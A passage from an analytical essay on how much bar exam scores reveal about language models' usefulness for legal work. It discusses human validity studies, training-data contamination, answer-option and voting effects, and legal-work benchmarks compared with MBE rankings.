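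They also argued that the bar exam overemphasizes subject knowledge and underemphasizes practical skills, which are hard to test in a standardized way. Language models are best at subject knowledge. They repeated this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), writing that GPT-4's reported rank "tells us remarkably little about AI's ability to practice law."

The best argument against relying on the score is that abilities found together in people may not be found together in models. A person who can work out who owes rent under an assigned lease can almost certainly also notice that a page of the lease is missing, or call the client to ask for it. Examiners don't need to test abilities that nearly every graduate has. But a model may answer the rent question correctly and be unable to do these other things, so a test that leaves them out can miss the abilities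 that matter most.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that models could pass exams with shallower reasoning than people need, because the models had seen so many similar questions. That claim was about the models of early 2023 and may not be true of today's. The argument about the content of the exam doesn't depend on it, because a model that reasons well about the facts it is given can still fail to ask for missing information.

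Narayanan and Kapoor wanted studies of professionals using AI tools in their jobs, rather than exams. Such a study would test a level 3 claim directly, without extrapolating from an exam.

### How much a pass is worth

A passing score is still some evidence that a model can assist lawyers. A model that failed the MBE would be a poor candidate for legal work, and a sensible buyer with nothing else to go on would choose one that passed. Kane's *The Role of Licensure Tests* (2005) lends some support to this view, describing the abilities that a bar exam measures as necessary for good practice but not sufficient. A low score is therefore a reason to keep a candidate out, even though a high score doesn't guarantee good practice. Knowing contract law doesn't make someone a good negotiator, but a lawyer who doesn't know it puts clients at risk.

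Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes it possible to work out how much a pass should count. All the numbers here are invented. Call a model "fit" if its research memos save time for a lawyer who checks them. Before seeing any scores, a buyer thinks that 30% of the models on the market are fit. Suppose that 95% of fit models pass the exam, and so do 10% of unfit ones. The probability that a model is fit, given that it passed, is

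(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.285 ÷ 0.355 ≈ 80%

Out of 1,000 models, 285 fit ones and 70 unfit ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the buyer's confidence that a model is fit from 30% to 80%, so on these numbers the exam is very informative.

Now suppose that developers get better at building models that pass exams, until 85% of unfit models pass as well. Nothing else changes:

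0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 ÷ 0.880 ≈ 32%

The buyer learns almost nothing from a pass, because 595 unfit models now pass alongside the 285 fit ones. Saturation weakens the inference because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the fit models' pass rate to the unfit models' pass rate, which has fallen from 9.5 to about 1.1. Nobody knows the real ratio for the MBE, but it must be close to 1 if nearly every model on the market passes. Even the weakest model in the table of 2026 scores did better than GPT-4.

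In the saturated case, 15 fit models and 105 unfit ones fail, so a model that fails has only about a 13% chance of being fit. The reply is therefore right that failing should count against a model, but it overstates what passing adds. Failing matters less for a narrow task such as finding renewal dates in leases, because the assumption that 95% of fit models pass would be wrong there.

How much a pass should persuade a buyer also depends on the buyer's starting belief. A buyer who wants a model that lawyers can rely on with limited checking might reasonably start at 5%, and a pass on the unsaturated exam would raise that only to 33%. Saturation doesn't imply that today's models are unfit. A buyer who already had good reason to think that 80% of them were fit would be 82% confident in one that passed the saturated exam, but almost all of that confidence would come from the other evidence.

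Adding more exams of the same kind would not help much either. If a model passed two exams and the results were independent, the buyer could apply the formula twice, and in the unsaturated case confidence would rise from 30% to 97%. But an unfit model that does well on one set of multiple-choice questions will probably do well on another, so most of that increase would be unjustified.

### Testing the work itself

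Kane wrote that evaluating performance in practice directly would probably be the preferred approach if it were feasible. This is very difficult to do for people, whose performance varies a great deal from task to task. A student may research one legal issue brilliantly and miss the point of a related one. The National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to build a reliable test in which observers watched medical students with real patients. When two observers saw the same student with different patients, their ratings agreed no better than chance. A fair test would need many tasks for every candidate, which would be slow and expensive and would put clients at risk. Examiners also can't easily check their exam against later performance, because the candidates who fail don't get to practice.

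Most of these obstacles are smaller when the candidate is a model. A law firm can give it hundreds of closed files without putting a client at risk, and graders can mark the answers without knowing which model produced them. The firm can also test models that failed the exam to see whether they do worse. Kane thought direct tests work best for narrowly defined jobs, which suits a firm that wants a tool for one task.

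Grading a model's legal work is still hard. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, argued that some legal uses of AI are much easier to evaluate than others, depending on how easily evaluators can identify a correct answer and observe the relevant information. Anyone with the lease can check whether a model gave the right renewal date. Advice to accept a settlement is much harder to grade, because if the client settles, nobody will see how the trial would have gone.

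## Whether the bar exam predicts good lawyering in people

A model's bar exam score impresses people partly because they trust the exam as a test of lawyers. Written exams became the usual way to license lawyers in the early twentieth century, but few researchers have checked whether high scorers do better work. The links they found are weak or hard to interpret.

Bar examiners use the exam only to establish minimum competence, meaning the basic knowledge and skill a new lawyer needs to avoid putting clients at risk. Kane wrote that the exam certifies what candidates can do when they take it and doesn't predict how they will perform later. He also did not claim that people who score far above the pass mark would be better lawyers than people who score just above it. On that view, a model's score of 95% is little more informative than a pass.

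### What new lawyers need

NCBE surveys lawyers about their work to decide what the exam should cover. It completed one such job analysis in 2012 and ran another in 2019 because the profession had changed. According to NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force*, the second survey was meant to provide data on what newly licensed lawyers do. IAALS, a research institute that studies the American legal system, counted nearly 15,000 valid responses from 56 jurisdictions. About a fifth came from lawyers licensed for three years or less, and the rest from people who had supervised such lawyers. A survey like this can show that new lawyers need contract law, but not that those who answer more contracts questions correctly serve their clients better.

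Merritt and Cornett (2020), in *Building a Better Bar*, tried to define minimum competence from lawyers' own accounts of their work. They held 41 focus groups with new lawyers and nine with supervisors, with 201 participants in all, according to Indisputably's *Study Finds That Law Schools Fail to Prepare Students*. From these they derived twelve "building blocks," which IAALS says include professional conduct, an understanding of legal processes and sources of law, and a grasp of threshold concepts (the basic ideas a subject depends on) in many subjects. The MBE tests mainly the threshold concepts. *Building a Better Bar* concludes that answering multiple-choice questions is little like the thinking lawyers do, and it recommends open-book exams and written performance tests instead. Focus groups are good at revealing skills that a survey might omit, but they can't establish which test best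 identifies people who have those skills.

### Ratings of new lawyers in Nevada

The most direct evidence on that point comes from *Putting the Bar to the Test*, in which Scott, Goggin and colleagues compared new Nevada lawyers' first bar exam scores with ratings of their work. They contacted 1,414 lawyers who had joined the Nevada bar after taking its exam between 2014 and February 2020, and 524 took part. Participants named supervisors, peers and a judge, who rated them from 1 to 5 on 26 skills that earlier research with Berkeley law graduates had identified as important to effective lawyering. Participants also rated themselves on five skills.

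Nevada's exam combined the MBE and the national performance test with the state's own essays. The table shows how much higher lawyers were rated if they scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for age, gender, race and time since the exam. The last column gives the share of the variation in ratings that the score alone explained, for the group where that share was largest.

| Score | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges | Variation explained, at most |
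|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 1% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| MBE | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Essays | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Performance test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Scott and colleagues judged these effects too small to matter in practice, but the percentages make them look smaller than they are. The researchers divided each change by 5, the top of the scale, although nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5. A 2% gain in self-ratings is 0.1 points, or a little over a fifth of their standard deviation of 0.44. Explaining 10% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32. A correlation of that size has some predictive value, but it was the MBE's best result with any group of raters, and the relationship with peer ratings was about zero.

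The performance test predicted good lawyering less well than the MBE did, although its tasks are more realistic. One likely reason is that the test is short. Kane put the reliability of a written section with six to ten tasks at about 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the MBE, and a performance test with only one or two tasks would probably be even less reliable. Chance strongly affects such a score, which weakens its correlation with any other measure. The Nevada result is therefore poor evidence that multiple-choice questions measure lawyering better than simulated work does.

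Participants chose their own raters, who may have rated them generously, and most of the lawyers contacted didn't take part. Nevada has nonetheless decided to change its exam. In May 2025, the state's Supreme Court approved a new licensing system that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

### Bar results and professional discipline

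Other researchers have used professional discipline as a sign of bad lawyering. The law professor Jeffrey Kinsler studied 7,256 Tennessee lawyers, using exam results from 2005 to 2014. According to Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam?* (2018), 8.6 of every 1,000 lawyers who passed on their first attempt had faced discipline, compared with 15.8 of those who needed two attempts and 26.3 of those who needed four or more. The rate in the last group was about three times the rate among first-time passers, but more than 97% of the group had not faced discipline.

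Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers. They had no individual bar scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admissions test results at his or her law school. They then used about 105,000 of the records to model the risk of discipline over a 35-year career. The risk was 3.7% for a typical first-time passer and 8.8% for someone who had just reached California's pass mark, then 1440 on a 2,000-point scale. For someone admitted with 1330, a mark that law school deans had proposed, they projected 19%. (David Faigman, who had argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that California failed too many graduates, later co-wrote the Nevada study.)

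The 19% figure deserves little weight. Anderson and Muller's statistical model gives everyone from the same school the same score, so it compares schools rather than individuals, and California had not been licensing people who scored 1330. But they also checked the general pattern without using schools. They compared lawyers admitted in December, most of whom had passed the first time, with those admitted in June, many more of whom were repeat takers. From the difference, they estimated that about 4% of first-time passers and over 12% of repeat takers face discipline within 35 years. They did not infer that low scores cause misconduct.

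In a Connecticut study, failing the exam predicted discipline until the researchers controlled for law school rank and grades, after which the effect was no longer statistically significant. Anderson and Muller attribute the change to the close relationship between grades and bar scores. Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, argues instead that grades and schools affect where people work. Graduates with weaker records more often practice alone or in small firms, where lawyers face more discipline, sometimes because they lack staff to help them keep up with clients. The Connecticut data fit both explanations. Discipline is also a poor measure of the legal knowledge that the exam tests, since only 4% of the Connecticut violations concerned competence.

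Markovic also looked at Wisconsin, which licenses graduates of its two law schools without a bar exam. Its lawyers drew 7.4 complaints a year per 100 lawyers, close to the average of 7.3 across the states he compared. But rates ranged from 4.2 in Delaware to 17.8 in Arizona, and differences that large could easily hide a modest effect of the exam. His comparison within Wisconsin is more informative. Lawyers there who had taken a bar exam were publicly disciplined at the same rate as those who had not.

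### The people who never practice

In most states, researchers can study only lawyers who eventually passed. If the exam works, it keeps out the people who would have done worst. Their absence weakens the correlation between scores and performance, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose that scores and performance correlate at 0.50 among everyone who takes the exam, that both follow a bell curve, and that 60% pass. Removing the bottom 40% reduces the standard deviation of the scores to 0.65 of its original size. If ρ is the correlation among all examinees and k is that 0.65, the correlation among those who passed is

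r = ρk ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²) = 0.325 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.35

The same formula, run backward, gives a rough estimate of how much the Nevada study might have understated the correlation. If 40% of examinees had been absent from its data, the MBE's best correlation of 0.32 would rise to about 0.46. The real correction is probably smaller, because the study used first-attempt scores and included 84 people who had failed at first, so only people who never passed were missing. Markovic cites an estimate that they make up about 5% of graduates from accredited law schools. Correcting for their absence would raise the correlation only to 0.35. The correlation with peers' ratings would still be near zero.

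This correction assumes that the relationship is the same below the pass mark as above it, which the examiners dispute. If legal knowledge matters mainly up to the pass mark, the correlation among practicing lawyers will be weak even when the exam works. In The Bar Examiner, Susan Case, then NCBE's director of testing, argued against judging the exam by lawyers' later success, partly because that comparison leaves out candidates who failed. She added that no fair measure of success covers every kind of practice, that a poor result might reflect a badly chosen pass mark, and that lawyers who know the law can still fail their clients through dishonesty or disorganization. She preferred to have experts judge whether the questions test what new lawyers need.

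Critics reply that a state shouldn't keep people out of a profession based on an untested claim. AccessLex's *Bar Examinations and Bar Passage* includes the argument that examiners haven't shown that the exam measures minimum competence, and that people can pass it and get a license without knowing how to interview a client. Markovic adds that those who never pass are more likely to be poor or from racial minorities, and may be unable to afford another attempt. Researchers therefore can't assume that people who never passed would have behaved like lawyers who passed on a later attempt.

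*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) partly gets around the missing data by studying four states that began requiring graduates of local law schools to take the bar exam in the 1980s. The lawyers licensed before the change presumably include some who would have failed. They had similar rates of public discipline to those licensed after it for the first decade of their careers. According to the paper's conclusion, as reprinted on TaxProf Blog, the exam requirement reduced the share of lawyers disciplined within 25 years from 5.1% to 3.9%.

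The bar exam may account for little of the difference in discipline rates, because the states changed other licensing rules at about the same time. All four adopted a separate ethics exam. Markovic reports that Rozema, in a larger study, estimated that the ethics exam reduces misconduct by a fifth, which would by itself lower the discipline rate from 5.1% to 4.1%. If the bar exam produced the whole difference only by keeping out the 5% of graduates who never pass, those graduates would have needed a discipline rate of about 28%, seven times that of the others. The figure falls to 12% if the exam kept out 15% of graduates, which is possible at these four schools.

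### Why a human correlation would not carry over

Even if better data showed a correlation of 0.7 between MBE scores and good lawyering, it would be a correlation among law graduates, and it couldn't measure the effect of anything they all share. Nearly all of them spent three years in law school. They have ordinary human memories, learn from more experienced colleagues, and can lose their licenses. Good lawyering may depend heavily on all of this without any of it affecting the correlation. A model differs from every person in the sample on these points, so the correlation provides no basis for predicting how it will perform.

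Part of the relationship between scores and performance might carry over to models. If knowing contract law helps a person advise a client, it should help a model too. But scores and performance can also rise together because something else, such as diligence, improves both. Above the Law quotes Kinsler as attributing bar exam failure to causes including poor study habits, and professional discipline to lack of diligence and incompetence. Someone who keeps to a study schedule for weeks will probably also return clients' calls and file documents on time. A model can pass without ever having kept to a schedule, so its score doesn't show whether it will act in October on a deadline it read about in March. That depends partly on whether its developers gave it a way to store the date and a reminder to act on it.

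People and models also differ in memory. People can't memorize thousands of old exam questions word for word, so a high score usually means that they can apply the rules. They also forget, so they learn to look things up. Scott and colleagues describe an experiment in which 16 practicing attorneys, all rated "super lawyers," took a simulated MBE. None would have passed, and those who had practiced longest got the fewest questions right. They had little reason to try hard, but the result suggests that lawyers can work well without remembering everything on the exam. A model, by contrast, may recall the rules very well but not reliably check them.

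Experience also matters. Participants in the Nevada survey had taken the exam between one and a half and seven years earlier, and those who had taken it longer ago tended to receive higher ratings. The raters were judging people who had kept learning on the job, often under supervision, whereas a model that a firm buys for its exam score doesn't come with that training.

The effect of personal liability is even harder to study in people, because every practicing lawyer is subject to it. Lawyers can lose their livelihood for inventing a fact or neglecting a case, which gives them a strong reason to check doubtful points before advising a client. The human studies therefore don't show how carefully someone with the same exam score would work without that incentive.

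## Experiments on what multiple-choice accuracy measures in a model

Studies of law graduates reveal little about how a model gets its answers, but researchers can run experiments on a model that they can't run on a person. They can search its training data, change the answer options, fill the questions with typos, or train it on exam questions alone, and then measure how much its score changes.

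### Exam questions in the training data

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions that Katz and colleagues used, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the exam in its contamination tables with a result of 0%. Katz and colleagues didn't mention the search in their March 2023 draft, and *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical article on language models in legal practice, mistakenly objected that OpenAI's documentation didn't state whether anyone had checked.

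As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, OpenAI's search for three random 50-character snippets of each question could miss reworded copies. If a study website had copied a question but changed every hundredth character, each snippet would have an even chance of including a change, so the search would miss the question about one time in eight (0.5³). If the website had changed every fiftieth character, the search would always miss it. OpenAI also didn't search the much smaller dataset from its later training on human feedback, where it thought a leak was unlikely.

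A match between a test question and the training data does not prove that the model benefited. OpenAI found matches for 39% of the questions in an LSAT, the law school admission test, and GPT-4 did worse on those questions (64% correct) than on the rest (84%). OpenAI did not search for the answers, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the questions' text without seeing the solutions.

Researchers outside the company can't search the training data, so they look for signs of memorization in the model's behavior. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tests for this with SARA, a set of questions about US tax law. The model must pick the original wording of a question from a list of options. If it succeeds more often than chance would predict, after a correction for any preference for certain positions in the list, it has probably seen the question before.

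Estimates of how many test questions are contaminated can vary widely with the detection method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test that covers dozens of subjects, including law. A web search under a conservative rule marked 13.8% of the questions as contaminated. When the researchers tested whether six leading models could reconstruct the questions, they found signs of memorization for 72.5%.

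New questions soon become hard to keep out of training data, because people copy them into repositories, forums and derivative datasets, and developers must exclude every copy (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026). Bar exam questions have spread this way. For *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues gathered 1,514 MBE practice questions from online study materials and released them as a public dataset.

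Another way to check for memorization is to compare a model's scores on old and new exams. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Andrew Shin (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B several years of the multiple-choice section of Japan's bar exam, without reference materials. The model scored between 69 and 94 points out of 175 on exams from 2019 to 2024 and 88 on the 2026 exam. If it had memorized the older exams, which have been online for years, it should have done better on them. But repeated runs of one system on the same exam can differ by 10 to 16 points, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

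### Changing the answer options

The most informative experiment on answer options is in *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which uses law school exams from the University of Zurich. The researchers selected 385 questions that each contain five statements. The answer is the combination of statements that fits the question, such as "i, iii and iv." Five statements allow 32 combinations (2⁵), and the researchers offered 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of them while keeping the question and statements the same. The table shows five of the seven models they tested.

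| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| Blind guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Some of the decline comes from having fewer lucky guesses. A common correction is

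(score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

With this correction, Gemini's accuracy still falls from 58% with four options to 34% with 32. The rest of the decline probably has to do with elimination. A model that can judge one or two statements correctly can often rule out most of the wrong combinations when there are four options, but it has to judge all five statements correctly when there are 32. If Gemini is equally accurate on each statement and its errors are independent, its accuracy per statement is the fifth root of its uncorrected 32-option score of 0.356, or about 81%. The same ability would then produce scores of 81% on a test that scores each statement separately, 69% with four combinations and 36% with all 32.

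The decline shows how much a short list of answers can help, but it isn't evidence that models reason differently from people, because people who know only part of the law would lose points too. GPT-4 probably got some help from the answer choices on the MBE, and a client's letter doesn't come with answer choices. Katz and colleagues found that in contracts, GPT-4's first choice was right 88% of the time, and the right answer was among its first two choices 97% of the time.

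The number of options also affects how the models rank. DeepSeek-V3 ranked third of the seven models with four options, nearly tied with GPT-4.1, but last with 32 options, ten points behind GPT-4.1. On a larger set of questions with 16 options, every model also did worse when the question asked which statements were incorrect.

*None of the Others* (2025) proposes a way to make memorized answers useless. Testers replace the right option with "None of the other answers," which then becomes the right answer. A model that has memorized a phrase associated with the question won't find it in the list, so it has to rule out the other options. But a low score could also occur because the model has learned that "none of the others" is usually wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tried a similar phrase both as the right answer and as a wrong one, which helps to separate this habit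 from reliance on memorized answers.

The method doesn't suit the MBE very well, because examinees must choose the best of four options. In the florist question, option D gives the right result for a wrong reason. If testers replaced option C with "none of the other answers," a careful lawyer might still choose D. Testers could more simply hide the question and show only the four options. A model that still scored well above 25% would have to be using clues in the options or recalling the question from its training data.

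### Typos and irrelevant sentences

All of these experiments give the model facts that are already organized. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) of Yale Law School argue that this is the main weakness of legal benchmarks. (David Shin is not the Shin who wrote the Japanese studies.) They define legal reasoning as applying the law to a well-formed question. Lawyering also includes first finding the relevant facts in a client's confused account and putting them in order, which someone has already done before a benchmark question reaches the model.

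Lou and Shin, who are concerned with people who go to court without a lawyer, cite an experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers wrote legal claims based on the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting the details that mattered. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay people's claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both groups.

Lou and Shin tested how messier input affects three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, using 100 English-language questions from LEXam, each with four options. In one version, they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word by deleting a letter, swapping two letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighboring key. In another, they surrounded the question with 20 or 60 sentences describing beautiful scenery. In a third, they scattered such sentences throughout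 the question and its options.

Accuracy generally fell, but more typos didn't always lower it further. All three experiments changed the ranking of the models. But they tested only three older models from one company on 100 questions, which is a small basis for any conclusion. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error of its score on 100 questions is about 5 points. An error of that size can easily reverse the order of two models with similar accuracy. Lou and Shin call the experiment a "primer" and don't draw firm conclusions from it.

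The altered text is also unlike a real client's letter. Few people misspell every second word, so the typo test is probably too harsh. The scenery test is probably too easy, because a description of a sunset is obviously irrelevant to the law. A florist might instead write a page about her landlord's rudeness and mention in passing that she signed something when she moved in.

Lou and Shin didn't test the most serious problem, which is a client leaving out a fact altogether. They cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer unanswerable questions. If this is also true of legal questions, the same training could improve a model's exam score and make it more likely to advise the florist without asking what she signed. Lou and Shin infer that better models could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people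 without them. That is possible, but they have no measurements of the gap over time.

Their distinction matters most for level 5 claims, because no lawyer tidies the facts when the public uses a model directly. They accept that current benchmarks may be a reasonable guide to how a model performs when a lawyer supplies the facts. Even this slightly overstates the benchmarks' value, since lawyers also give models whole files to search, and much of a file is irrelevant.

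### Training a model for the exam

Developers can raise a model's exam score by training it on similar questions, and some of the gain may be unrelated to law. Fernandes and colleagues used their 1,514 practice questions to train two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tested them on 200 other MBE questions. They averaged the results across many prompts and output formats. With 20 training questions per subject, Llama 3's average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 52.5%, and more questions didn't improve it further. Llama 2's rose from 18.5% to 36.8%, but this took up to 225 questions per subject.

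Before training, however, the grading program couldn't find an answer in 30.5% of Llama 3's responses and marked them all wrong. In some of them, the model had repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. Among the responses with a readable answer, its accuracy was already about 52% (35.8 ÷ 69.5), compared with about 53% after training on 20 questions per subject. Nearly all of the average gain therefore came from learning to give an answer in the required form. For Llama 2, the same calculation gives a rise from 32% to 39%, so that model may have become somewhat better at answering the questions.

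Fernandes and colleagues graded only the chosen letter and didn't check whether the explanations were correct. They wrote that doing well on the MBE doesn't show that a model can support lawyers, and that their models were good only at questions in the MBE's format.

The format made even more difference on the Japanese bar exam. Its multiple-choice section often asks candidates to judge several statements together, and one mistake can lose them all the points for a question. In an earlier paper, *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026), Andrew Shin tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 2024 exam, which had a pass mark of 93 out of 175. The model averaged 67.0 points without extra training. Training it on complete questions from earlier exams raised the average to 92.3. Training it on 2,770 separate true-or-false statements taken from the exams lowered the average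 to 64.0, even though these also contained plenty of bar exam law.

Shin then added self-verification, in which the model sees its own answer and corrects it only if it is clearly wrong. The average rose from 92.3 to 94.7, just enough to pass. He concluded that the technique works with any model, but his later study of Qwen3.8-27B contradicts this. When Shin showed that model the text of the laws it had cited and asked it to check its answers, it corrected 38 wrong answers but changed 44 right answers to wrong ones.

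### What voting adds

The later study also shows how much of a score can depend on how testers run the model. The table shows Qwen3.8-27B's scores as Shin added one component at a time.

| Setup | 2024 exam | 2026 exam |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 93 | 99 |
| Model alone, always choosing the likeliest next word | 60 | 65 |
| Some randomness in word choice, more room to answer | 79 | 88 |
| Retrieved laws and case summaries, average of four runs | 111.8 | 108.3 |
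| Training on its own correct answers, average of four runs | 115.0 | 115.8 |
| Vote among four runs | 129 | 130 |

The first change added 19 points in one year and 23 in the other without giving the model any new legal information. The model had been repeating itself and running out of room before it reached an answer.

The last change added another 14 points in each year. Shin ran the model four times on every question and scored its most common answer. This kind of voting can raise a score without adding any legal knowledge. For example, on a test of 100 questions with two plausible answers each, a model might choose the right answer 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% of the time on the other 30. A single run will average 54 correct answers (70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4). With enough runs, the answer the model chooses more often will nearly always win the vote. The model will then get almost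 all of the 70 questions right and almost all of the 30 wrong, so its score will rise to about 70.

A gain from voting is evidence that some of the model's errors were random and that it favored the right answer on more questions than a single run suggested. A law firm could use this by running each question several times and sending a lawyer those on which the answers differ. But voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes consistently. It also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for letters and numbers but much harder for research memos.

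Voting can change which system looks better. On the 2026 exam, the model averaged 103.8 points with an older version of Shin's retrieval system and 108.3 with the newer one, but after voting it scored 126 with the older version and 118 with the newer. On the 2024 exam, the newer version scored higher both on average and after voting. Anyone comparing two published scores therefore needs to know how many runs went into each.

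### Models that score above 90%

Several of these objections matter much less for today's best models. These models rarely fail an exam because a program can't read their answers. Lucky guesses also have little effect, since a score of 95% on four-option questions is still about 93% after correcting for guessing. Voting can add at most five points to a raw score of 95%.

Contamination is harder to dismiss, but there is a limit to how much it can explain. Suppose that a model scores 95% on the MBE and has memorized the answers to a share c of the questions, all of which it gets right. Its accuracy on the remaining questions is

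(0.95 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If a model that scores 95% has memorized half of the exam, it still gets 90% of the other half right. It would have to have memorized about 84% of the exam for its accuracy on the rest to fall to 68%, the student average. Memorization could therefore explain the small differences between leading models, but it is unlikely to account for most of their lead over law graduates. This calculation doesn't cover gains from training on similar questions.

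It is less clear how much these models still depend on having a short list of answers. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on LEXam questions with 16 options, the highest of the models Fan and colleagues tested. Its successor GPT-5.4 answers 94% of MBE questions correctly. The LEXam questions are partly in German and often concern Swiss law, so the number of options explains only some of that gap. Lou and Shin's objection is also unresolved because they didn't test any leading models, though repeating their experiment with better ones would be inexpensive.

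The objection about narrow training still applies in full. In Shin's study, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 and 171 out of 175 on two Japanese bar exams. It also reviewed contract clauses on behalf of a client, and its reviews covered 47.5% of the points taken from official commentary on model contracts. Shin didn't test any human lawyers, so a good lawyer might also miss many of the points, and Opus graded its own reviews, which may have raised its score. Still, one couldn't tell from its exam scores that it would miss more than half of the points.

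Training Qwen3.8-27B on its own correct exam answers and some sample contract reviews raised its score on the 2026 exam from 118 to 130, with voting in both cases, but its contract reviews didn't improve. They covered 22% of the points, compared with 24% before the training, a difference that could be due to chance.

The exam records only which option a model chose, so even a perfect score would leave out the reasoning behind each answer. Shin's model answered one civil law question correctly in all four runs, but in one run it supported a correct conclusion with a Supreme Court case number that wasn't in its materials and that Shin couldn't verify. The answer still earned full marks, though a lawyer who copied the explanation into a brief could have cited a case that doesn't exist.

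## Tests built from legal work

Some benchmarks grade legal work itself, such as a research answer, a list of drafting errors or a memo on a merger. Chen and colleagues gave twelve models both the MBE and several of these tests. Their results allow a rough check of whether models that do better on the MBE also do better at legal work. That correlation would be the convergent evidence needed to treat an exam score as a sign that a model can assist lawyers.

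### Four tests and how they are scored

ContractScrub imitates the final check that lawyers give a contract before the parties sign it, when they look for leftover drafting errors such as a reference to the wrong clause or an undefined capitalized term. Nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice marked up 44 commercial contracts, recording the errors already there and inserting more. The model must list each error and its location. Its score is recall, the share of the marked errors it finds, averaged over nine categories. Chen and colleagues chose recall because a lawyer can quickly dismiss a false alarm, while a missed error stays in the contract.

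Query Sufficiency tests for the skill that the florist's case calls for. It has 144 legal questions, and each leaves out between one and six facts that the answer depends on. In one, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the question doesn't mention which state's law applies or who owns the goat. A model gets credit for naming a missing fact, asking about it, or making its answer depend on it. The score combines recall with precision, the share of the facts it flags that really are missing:

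F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The formula penalizes omissions more than needless questions. If four facts are missing, a model that flags two of them and nothing else scores 56%, while one that flags three of them and three irrelevant points scores 68%. Every question in the set is missing at least one fact, so the test can't show whether a model asks for more information when people have already supplied all the facts.

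PRBench Hard, from the data company Scale AI, consists of 250 difficult legal conversations. Experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each one. Most criteria add points when met, but some describe harmful behavior and subtract points. A response that earns 24 of 40 possible points and loses 12 would score 30%.

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. An agent receives the documents for a legal matter and must produce finished legal work from them. Harvey says the benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 criteria written by experts. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one of Harvey's examples, the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent must search eight major contracts and some related documents for change-of-control provisions, which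 can give the other party rights when a company gets a new owner. It must then assess the risks, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The task has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that Harvey hid in the documents.

### The MBE ranking against the others

The table lists the twelve models in order of MBE score. The LAB figures are almost certainly the share of criteria met, because models rarely meet all the criteria of a task in other researchers' tests.

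| Model | MBE rank | LAB rank | LAB | ContractScrub | Query Sufficiency | PRBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 11 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 86.9 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 4 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 51.0 | 31.3 |
| Thomson 1.0-Large | 4 | 2 | 85.7 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | 80.9 | 51.1 | 55.8 | 28.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 12 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 | 25.2 |
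| Snowdon 1.0-Large | 7 | 10 | 56.3 | 55.4 | 51.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8 | 7 | 70.6 | 40.9 | 52.7 | 29.2 |
| Thomson 1.0-Small | 9 | 5 | 73.4 | 44.6 | 59.4 | 31.4 |
| Snowdon 1.1-Small | 10 | 6 | 71.5 | 38.5 | 54.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 11 | 8 | 69.5 | 39.6 | 55.7 | 26.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 9 | 60.5 | 36.5 | 47.4 | 19.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best MBE score and the second-worst LAB score. To see how far the two rankings agree overall, one can calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

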